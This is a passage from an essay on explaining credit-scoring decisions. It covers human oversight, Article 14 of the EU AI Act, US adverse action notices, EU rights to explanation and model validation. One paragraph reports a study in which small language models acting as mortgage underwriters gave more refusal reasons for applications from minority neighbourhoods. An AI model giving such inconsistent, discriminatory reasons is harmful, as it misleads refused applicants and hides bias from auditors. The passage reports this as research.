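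The comparison with appeals is also imperfect. Babic and colleagues note that an appeals court normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. But the applicant with a stranger's missed payment on her file disputes the facts. Even if the lender gave an excellent justification for refusing people with two missed payments, she would still not get her loan.

### Outcomes and the right to contest

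Buijsman argues that an accurate model is not enough even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because it does not guarantee accurate final decisions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help because people usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, relying too much on the AI, among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and spent less time and effort on the task.

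Neither experiment shows that an explanation would have helped. People who accepted every answer about the hotel reviews would have scored 86%, so that result could equally justify removing the person who checks the answers. The recruiters did better with a worse system, not with an explanation. Buijsman accepts that attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions, but he thinks this is because they don't make models understandable. He may be right, but his position is hard to refute because he can say that any explanation that fails to help didn't explain enough.

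His best evidence is a study by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

Buijsman's other argument about outcomes is that institutions need explanations to learn from errors. Some causes are easy to guess without an explanation tool, as when Tesla cars slowed down because their software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose, but Buijsman concedes that even when developers know the cause, they can often only retrain the system. Similarly, a lender can spot bad bureau matches by reading a few files, but may need to examine the model to learn why it scores seasonal workers badly.

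The procedural arguments do not depend on outcomes, so showing that a system is more accurate does not rebut them. Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to plan around the rules that govern them and to challenge mistakes. Lazar argues that systems with power over people cannot be legitimate without explanations, even if their decisions are the best possible.

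Still, an applicant does not need an explanation for every kind of challenge. Buijsman notes that someone who disputes the data needs to know which data the lender used. She needs an account of the reasoning only if she disputes the reasoning. The applicant whose file includes a stranger's missed payment therefore needs to see that file. If a nurse on rotating contracts has a correct file but disputes the reasoning, she needs to know how the model treated her short time in the job.

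### The case against post-hoc explanation

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact. One of their arguments follows from their definition of an explanation as a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. If an explanation matched the original model completely, the original would be interpretable and nobody would need the explanation. So any post-hoc explanation of a truly opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

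This argument works against attempts to replace a whole model, such as a surrogate tree, but not against narrow claims. "Without the high debt, this applicant's score would fall from 5 to 1" can be completely true even if the rest of the model remains opaque, and one extra run is enough to check it. The paper also criticizes only explanations meant to give users trust, and accepts that the same tools are useful for debugging. An officer looking for a wrong entry is doing something closer to debugging than to seeking reassurance.

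Afroogh and colleagues propose verification as an alternative, in which experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This suits a validator who has thousands of past loans to check. A loan officer can verify the entries in a refused applicant's file, but not the prediction that she would have defaulted.

Intervention therefore does not always require an explanation. A loan officer who checks every reported missed payment with the credit bureau can overturn wrong refusals without knowing anything about the model. But he needs some explanation of the model to object to the weight it gave a correct entry, or to choose what to check when he cannot check everything.

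### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A lender can have its system pass doubtful cases to an officer instead of deciding them. If the refusal threshold is 0.20, the system might refer every applicant who scores between 0.15 and 0.25. The applicant with a score of 0.23 would then get a human review, whatever the reason for her score.

This catches cases in which a small error could change the decision, but it misses large errors because they push the score out of the range. If the stranger's record had also contained a default and raised her score to 0.60, the system would have refused her without a review. A score's distance from the threshold also doesn't measure how uncertain the score is. The training data might include thousands of borrowers like one scored at 0.20 and almost none like the seasonal worker scored at 0.60.

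The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person on their own. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may decide the case anyway if nobody has built a referral mechanism. The EDPS suggests triggers that do not depend on the score, such as income records that conflict with a person's declared income. In lending, a mismatch between the address on the application and the one in the bureau's file would be a good trigger for finding debts in the file that belong to someone else.

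Another design refers every possible refusal to a person. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without help from the AI. The employees pay many of these claims, and anyone whose claim they reject can get reasons from a person. The insurer spot-checks the automatic payments, so it may miss some that it should not have made. A lender that copied this design would risk £6,000 on each bad loan it approved automatically, and its officers would have to assess the hardest files without a score.

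### Judging before seeing the output

An officer who has already written down his own decision cannot simply adopt the model's. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine whether reviewers should record a judgement before seeing the output. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter arrangement, in which one person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

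The researchers tested this arrangement on existing data, not in a live experiment. They took more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, combined people into every possible pair, and calculated how often each pair and the AI would have reached the right answer. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also did better than AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.

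The gain in accuracy hides a loss in error-catching. The figures below cover cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right answer when the AI was right | Right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw contrary advice mostly stuck to their own answer, so they resisted wrong advice well but often rejected right advice too. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, agreeing with it more often raised the second person's overall accuracy. But a lender that wanted to catch as many of the model's errors as possible would do better with the first method.

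A simple calculation shows why. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the arrangement's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The middle term covers the AI's mistakes, which are corrected only when both people are right. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, total accuracy is about 83%, but the two people correct only 49% of the AI's errors. With h = 0.51, they correct 26%. Credit officers may be closer to 26%, because they have so little basis for judging risk themselves. One of the ten datasets involved predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, a task much like predicting default. The arrangement helped there too, which is somewhat encouraging.

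Independent judgement also takes staff time, because one person has to judge every case and a second was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For 1,000 loan applications, that means 1,220 to 1,490 human judgements. Even then, two people who read the same wrong bureau file may well make the same mistake as the model.

### Monitoring groups and stopping the system

Some errors cannot be seen in a single applicant's file. Suppose borrowers with seasonal pay and scores between 0.15 and 0.20 default only 8% of the time, while others with the same scores default at the predicted rate. The model then overstates the risk of seasonal workers, and a validator can discover this from repayment records alone. Many seasonal workers whom the lender refuses for scores just above 0.20 would probably have repaid.

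The validator can't confirm that directly, because refused applicants have no repayment records. Comparing approval rates avoids this problem, but an overseer can reasonably doubt that a small difference in rates shows unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose provider expects women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the minimum, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

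Group figures also do not show which individuals the model has wronged or which input was responsible. Where staff review only a sample of decisions, the EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more frequent checks where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also wants the findings to lead to changes in the system, since reviewing past decisions does not by itself help people outside the sample.

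Stopping a system requires even less understanding. If refusals jump from 30% to 55% on the night of a software update, a manager can suspend the letters and restore the previous version before anyone knows the cause. This works for sudden faults that affect many people, but it does not fix faults that the previous version shares or recall letters already sent. The lender also needs enough staff to handle applications while the system is off, or nobody will be willing to turn it off.

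### Models that people can read

Interpretable-by-design models can be much more flexible than a points card. A generalised additive model computes

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where b is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. An officer can find the applicant's income, debt and missed payments on their curves, read off the contributions and add them up. Some versions include terms for pairs of inputs. The earlier loan formula, s = 2d + m + 2dm, needs one, because no sum of separate curves can reproduce its extra two points for having both problems.

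In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared several readable models on six datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from boosted trees. BAM, Koike's own model, adds up 15 components, each a single smooth peak or dip over two inputs. Each score in the first two columns is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Income (higher is better) | Diabetes (higher is better) | Bicycle hire, prediction error (lower is better) |
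|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.825 | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.928 | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.929 | 0.831 | 49.4 |
| BAM | 0.912 | 0.824 | 66.0 |

The simplest model loses very little accuracy on the diabetes data but has almost three times the error of the best one on bicycle hire, probably because demand depends on combinations of inputs, such as the hour and the type of day. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the more general point that additive models lose accuracy where many inputs interact but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

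Comparisons with opaque models are also fairly encouraging. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as competitive with boosted trees and random forests on standard datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own benchmark compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to predict the best one from a dataset's properties, so a lender has to try several on its own records.

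Even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. If a readable model approved 50 more bad loans among 10,000 applications, the lender would lose £300,000. It would have to weigh this loss against the errors that officers could find only with the readable model, and a benchmark of predictive accuracy cannot measure how many of those there would be.

Not every "readable" model is easy to read. Koike argues that EBM curves and surfaces are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against existing knowledge of the subject. BAM's shapes are simpler, but there are still 15 of them. Billa and colleagues measured interpretability by proxies such as tree size, so their benchmark does not show whether a loan officer could use the models. A readable model still gives the wrong score if the file mistakenly includes someone else's missed payment, although the officer can see how much that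 entry affects the score, as with the points card.

### Article 14 clause by clause

European law covers both understanding a system and having the power to overrule it. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the duty concerns |
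|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Understanding the system |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Understanding oneself |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understanding the output |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power over a decision |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Power over the system |

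Clause (c) comes closest to requiring explanations, but it mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. A points card with clear instructions might satisfy it. Clause (d) applies "in any particular situation" and does not require a person to understand the output before overriding it. A system would fail clause (d) if it gave no way to change a refusal, however good its charts, and would fail clause (c) if its score were unintelligible, even with a working override button.

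Laux and Ruschemeier point out that clause (b) requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce the bias. A provider might put a warning on the screen and consider the duty fulfilled, even if officers went on accepting every refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the clause more strictly, because Article 14 as a whole requires effective oversight.

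A stricter reading would be difficult to enforce. One wrong refusal cannot prove automation bias, since a careful officer might have made the same decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine working conditions or time stamps showing how long each review took. Clause (b) also addresses the company that provides the system, while the bank that uses it controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. Article 26 requires the bank to assign competent people with training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on the bias, so that companies have to keep up with what reduces it.

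These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private lender with an older model could therefore remain outside these rules for years.

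### Authority, time, workload and controls

The EDPS lists the belief that reviewers have real authority among mistaken assumptions about human oversight. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Individual reviewers with formal power may still hesitate to override a system, because a wrong override is their mistake, while a wrong output they accept looks like the system's mistake.

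The employer's goals also shape how people use their authority. The EDPS reports recruitment and lending experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. An explanation that exposed discrimination might have made little difference to someone who thought their employer wanted the discriminatory result.

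Too little time or too much work can defeat oversight just as completely. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing these notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review. A bank that gives its officers eight minutes per file and measures them by how many they close creates the same incentive.

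The controls also have to work under real conditions. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down. A loan officer faces a similar, less urgent problem if reversing a refusal takes six screens and a manager's signature while accepting it takes one click. He also needs a way to correct the entry that led to the refusal, or the system may refuse the applicant the next time she applies.

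Even with authority, time and good controls, people become less watchful when errors are rare. Airport security addresses this with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they found or missed them. A bank could likewise add test files to an officer's queue, each with a known error such as a stranger's missed payment or an income with a digit missing, and intercept the decisions before they take effect. The bank could then measure what share of these errors officers catch, which a count of overrides doesn't show, and compare that share with and without explanations on the screen.

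## Reasons given to people who are refused credit

A refused applicant can sometimes spot a mistake that every officer overlooked, because she knows which missed payments are hers, but she first has to learn what counted against her. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and people in the European Union can demand an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

### The US adverse action notice

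The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Amendments in 1976 required lenders to give reasons for refusals, partly on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves will discriminate less. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender must send an adverse action notice if it refuses credit on roughly the terms requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. For a new application, it has 30 days from the date the application is complete. The notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them.

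The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of these rules, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to name it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Shanklin and colleagues read these comments as a legal requirement of faithfulness, under which a lender may not give a sensible reason that the model did not use.

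The comments otherwise require very little. They don't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently.

Lenders may also choose how to pick the reasons. The comments describe two methods for scoring systems and allow any other that gives substantially similar results. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented scorecard, where more points are better.

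| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 30 |

Payment history is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 15 points against 8 for time in the job. Under the second, the main reason is time in the job, with a shortfall of 18 points against 12 for payment history. A notice can name both reasons in this case, but on a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of method can determine whether a disputed late payment appears on the notice.

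The comments also cover decisions that involve a person. If a score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score falls into a grey band and an officer reviews the file and refuses, the reasons must come from both those factors and what the officer reviewed. If the application passes scoring but the officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what he reviewed. An officer who overrules an approval therefore has to supply his own reasons, and nobody can test them by changing one input and rerunning the decision.

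### The rules since 2025

The CFPB had issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. The first, from 2022, said that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex the algorithm. The second, published in the Federal Register in April 2024, covered the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB's announcement of the second circular gave the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of her spending. "Purchasing history" would probably be too broad a reason, and the lender would need to give details of the spending that led to the cut.

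In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The statute and the official comments stayed in place, so lenders still have to name the factors their models scored. But they have lost guidance on how narrowly to describe those factors, so a lender that prefers vague categories has more room to argue for them.

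A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made a larger change. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says that intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or sex. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still cover unintended effects. The duty to notify applicants of adverse action remains, and the CFPB's web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists it among the topics covered.

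Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups and two firms that work on fair lending sued in Washington in May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. Neither case should affect the notice duty, because the rule did not change it.

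### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

With a points card, a lender can read the reasons off the card. With a neural network it needs a procedure. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method of Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, amounts to five steps:

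1. Group closely related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as late payments.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Compute the gap between the applicant's risk and the reference profile's risk, in log-odds.
4. Divide the gap among the factors by their Shapley values, with this one profile as the reference (a version called Baseline Shapley).
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

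The researchers tried this on simulated credit card data with ten inputs and 50,000 customers. The imaginary lender refused anyone with a default risk above 25%. The reference profile had the 75th percentile value for every input and a risk of 1.6%. They explained the refusals of two applicants, whose risks were 29.4% and 85.8%.

| Factor | Contribution, applicant at 29.4% | Contribution, applicant at 85.8% |
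|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Share of credit in use | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.92 |

The first applicant's notice would list her credit history and her inquiries, which are lenders' requests for her file after she applies for credit. The second applicant's notice would list late payments and credit history.

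Grouping matters for the second applicant. Without it, the four largest inputs would be accounts at least 30 days late, the amount past due, the length of credit history and accounts at least 60 days late, so three of the four lines on the notice would describe the same problem. Grouping also keeps the procedure from scoring applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no late accounts and a large amount overdue. It also reduces computation, because five factors need 32 model runs, while ten separate inputs need 1,024.

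Combining several variables into one factor makes the reason for a refusal vaguer. Sudjianto and Burakov, whose simulation of refused applicants used the same kind of comparison, put an applicant's credit limit, balance and share of credit in use into one factor. If that factor ranks first, the lender does not know which of the three to name, and the applicant does not know whether to pay down her balance or ask for a higher limit.

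Nair and colleagues also want lenders to constrain the model. For example, predicted risk should never fall when the number of late accounts rises, because no lender could sensibly explain a refusal if late payments improved an applicant's score. They imposed such constraints on six of the ten inputs, and the constrained network did slightly better on new data than an unconstrained one. It ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for the unconstrained network. They are also wary of tree-based models, because their scores move in jumps and two almost identical applicants on either side of a jump can get different decisions.

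One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants shows what can happen without such a constraint. Her oldest account was 294 months old, while the approved applicants in the comparison averaged 81 months. Yet the age of her file counted against her, contributing more to her refusal than anything except a recent serious delinquency. The researchers had designed the simulation so that people who use much of their credit are less risky if their files are young, and the model had learned this. A notice reading "length of credit history" would be faithful to the model, and the comments would allow the wording, but almost anyone who received it would conclude that 24 years was too short.

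### Which of the procedure's choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examined two of the choices in Nair's procedure, the reference profile and the treatment of interactions. For the reference profile, they find good reasons to use someone close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. One of the two official methods uses people at or slightly above the threshold. And a notice meant to teach applicants where they fell short should measure them against the standard they missed, which may be much lower than that of an excellent customer.

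Nair's procedure can compare an applicant with the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and the paper discusses doing so, but its worked example uses a far safer profile. The applicant, whose risk was 29.4%, missed the threshold by only 0.22 in log-odds, whereas the explanation divides up the gap of 3.24 between her and that profile. Her credit history is listed first, although she can do nothing about it except wait. The order of the reasons does not show that she would probably have been approved if she had applied for less credit elsewhere that year, since her recent inquiries contributed 1.17, about five times her shortfall.

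Choosing which reasons to give is harder when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to her log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the entry for credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

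Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. When two factors are each enough to cause the same penalty, like the two credit bureaus' reports of the same debt, changing either one has no effect, so neither gets any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes do not settle how to rank factors that interact, and that a lender using Shapley values to rank them still needs to justify that choice. They leave the procedure's other choices, such as how to combine the comparisons into one ranking, for later work.

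In that example, a lender could avoid the difficulty by naming all four factors, which the comments allow. This helps less with a real model, which may use dozens of factors when there is room to list only about four. A lender could also rerun the model, replacing one factor at a time, and add to the list any factor whose replacement alone would reverse the refusal.

### Tests of notice reasons

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, ran an early large test of tools for explaining credit refusals with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Their *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) compared products from seven companies with open-source methods. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered to a refusal, but none was best at every task lenders face. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and tools have changed.

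Later evidence suggests that the choice of software affects the leading reason for a refusal less than the choice of comparison group does. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, two other boosted-tree programs gave the same leading reason as the first for 94% to 97% of refused applicants when the comparison group stayed the same. Using a different group changed the leading reason for about a third of them.

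Language models raise a different problem, because they can write reasons as well as make decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several small ones as mortgage underwriters. The researchers made two versions of each real application, one with a property in a mainly minority neighbourhood and one in a White neighbourhood. When a model refused both versions, the minority-neighbourhood version got more reasons for refusal in nearly every combination of state and minority group.

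Mistral-7B had the largest gaps. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was White. But it refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit that counted only refusals would have shown almost no difference. The two versions describe the same application, so it is unlikely that both lists of reasons are accurate. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 4.5 to 6 reasons on average, more than the CFPB considers useful.

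### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was long unclear how much information this requires, and whether the duty applies to a credit agency that only supplies a score. The EU's Court of Justice answered the second question in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, ruling that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency is therefore not exempt merely because its client sends the refusal.

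The first question came up in a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company claimed trade secrecy and disclosed little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

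A Viennese court asked an expert what CK would have needed to check the company's explanation for herself. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the scores the same rule gave other people in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the applicant, CK, was entitled to a fuller explanation than she had received. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and she must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual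 explanation. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one shown to CK, the company has to explain the difference.

The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness too, but CK cannot enforce it by herself. She noticed something was wrong because a very good score did not fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false reason that fitted the refusal, such as a recent change of address, she would have had no reason to suspect it. Trade secrets need not prevent a check. The Court ruled that a company relying on secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority with the formula could test a counterfactual by running the formula on the changed inputs, which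 is probably the most practical method.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a further right to an explanation of decisions that a business or public body bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including credit scoring systems. A person who believes such a decision has significantly harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article can cover a refusal by an officer who considered a score and then made the decision himself. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and the organisation that used the system must give the explanation. A bank that buys its scores from an agency will therefore need enough information from the agency to explain its decisions.

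### Correcting the file

Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment, but her notice gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the main reason for refusal. She can tell from this that something is wrong, but she needs the record itself to find out which account or month is involved.

In the United States, when a lender refuses an applicant because of a missed payment, her access to that information depends on where the lender got it. If it came from a credit bureau, the notice must name the bureau, and she can get a free copy of her file and dispute the entry. If it came from someone else, such as her landlord, she has a weaker right. According to Federal Reserve guidance on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she has 60 days to make a written request for the nature of the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental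 history, which lenders can get from a credit bureau or another source.

If a lender used a credit score, the same act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are among them. These factors explain the score and are easy to confuse with the reasons for the refusal, which may be different. The CFPB's comments state that listing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty.

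Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment treats the right to access one's data as separate from the right to an explanation.

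A faithful reason can help a refused applicant find errors in her file, but if she has the whole file she can find them without it. The reason saves her time by pointing to the right page, which matters more when the file has hundreds of entries. It may not point to the error, as with the misreported credit use in Shanklin and colleagues' example. Even if she finds the error, she may have to apply again, because Regulation B requires the lender to state its reasons but not to reconsider.

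### Changing behaviour

A reason that accurately reflects the decision is least adequate as advice. An applicant given the reason "share of credit in use" does not learn whether to aim for 50% or 20%, and the comments do not require the lender to tell her. "Length of credit history" is either something she cannot change or misleading, as it would be for the woman with the 24-year-old account.

A refusal may also have several grounds, each sufficient on its own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in explanations that language models write for denied requests. In one case, an application for food assistance had at least three separate grounds for denial. One was that the applicant was studying at least half-time and did not qualify for a student exemption. An explanation that gave only this ground would be true, but if she dropped a course to get below half-time, she could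 still be turned down on one of the others.

A refused applicant would get more from the kind of counterfactual the EU judges had in mind in *Dun & Bradstreet*, provided it covered every change she needed to make. "With your credit use below 30% and no new inquiries for a year, we would have approved you" gives her a target. But the lender may have retrained its model by the time she meets that target, and neither Regulation B nor the judgment obliges the lender to approve her for meeting it.

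### Contesting the decision

A nurse on rotating contracts who disputes the lender's reasoning, rather than its data, needs to know the actual reason she was refused. If her notice lists "time in current job" but the model refused her because of her debts, a letter explaining that short contracts are normal in nursing won't address the reason for the refusal, however convincing it is.

A refused applicant also needs someone who will listen to her. The GDPR gives her the right to have a person intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment treats the explanation as a means to those ends. The US notice carries no comparable right to a review, so a bank officer may or may not look at the file again.

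Discrimination is the hardest thing to contest with a notice. The duty to give true reasons may deter a lender from using race directly, because the lender would then have to admit it or lie. It does much less to prevent the use of neutral inputs that stand in for race. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS. A notice reading "rental history" would be accurate, but the applicant could not tell from it whether her rental history had served as a measure of reliability or, in effect, of where people of her background live.

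To find out, someone has to compare many applicants, as the researchers did with their paired mortgage applications, but a single applicant has only her own notice. Such a comparison has also been less useful to her under Regulation B since July 2026, because a disproportionate effect alone no longer breaks the rule. She would have to show that the lender chose or applied the criterion in order to disadvantage people like her, and even an accurate list of the factors in her score contains no information about the lender's intentions.

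## How banks use explanations to validate models and review fraud alerts

A bank's model validators have every applicant's file, while a refused applicant who suspects discrimination has only her own notice. Validators don't overrule individual decisions, but a fault they find can lead to a change that affects every later applicant. Fraud analysts decide one alert at a time and can't change the model.

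### Checking a whole model

A validator can rank a model's inputs by the average length of their bars over several thousand past files, much as Lin and Wang did with credit card accounts. The ranking does not show whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the validator also draws a partial dependence plot. To do this, the validator sets income to £20,000 in every file, averages the model's scores, repeats this at £25,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve. If predicted risk rises with income, either the data or the model is probably wrong.

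Averages can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half self-employed, and an extra £5,000 of income lowers the risk by four percentage points for salaried applicants and raises it by four for self-employed ones. The curve is flat, so income appears to have no effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention two alternatives. Individual conditional expectation plots draw one curve per file, which would make the split visible. Accumulated local effects plots add up the effects of small changes, which avoids scoring odd files, such as one with a £20,000 income and a £900,000 mortgage.

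Validators also look for inputs that leak the outcome. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted, and one field records whether the collections department has ever phoned the borrower. The department phoned 900 of the defaulters and nobody else. A model that relies on this field will do very well on past loans. But no new applicant has had such a call, and among past borrowers without one, only 100 of 9,100 defaulted. A model that used only this field would therefore put every applicant's risk at 1.1%, and the lender would approve them all. An attribution ranking exposes this defect by placing the field first by a wide margin, but the validator still has to know when the collections department makes its calls to recognize the field as a leak.

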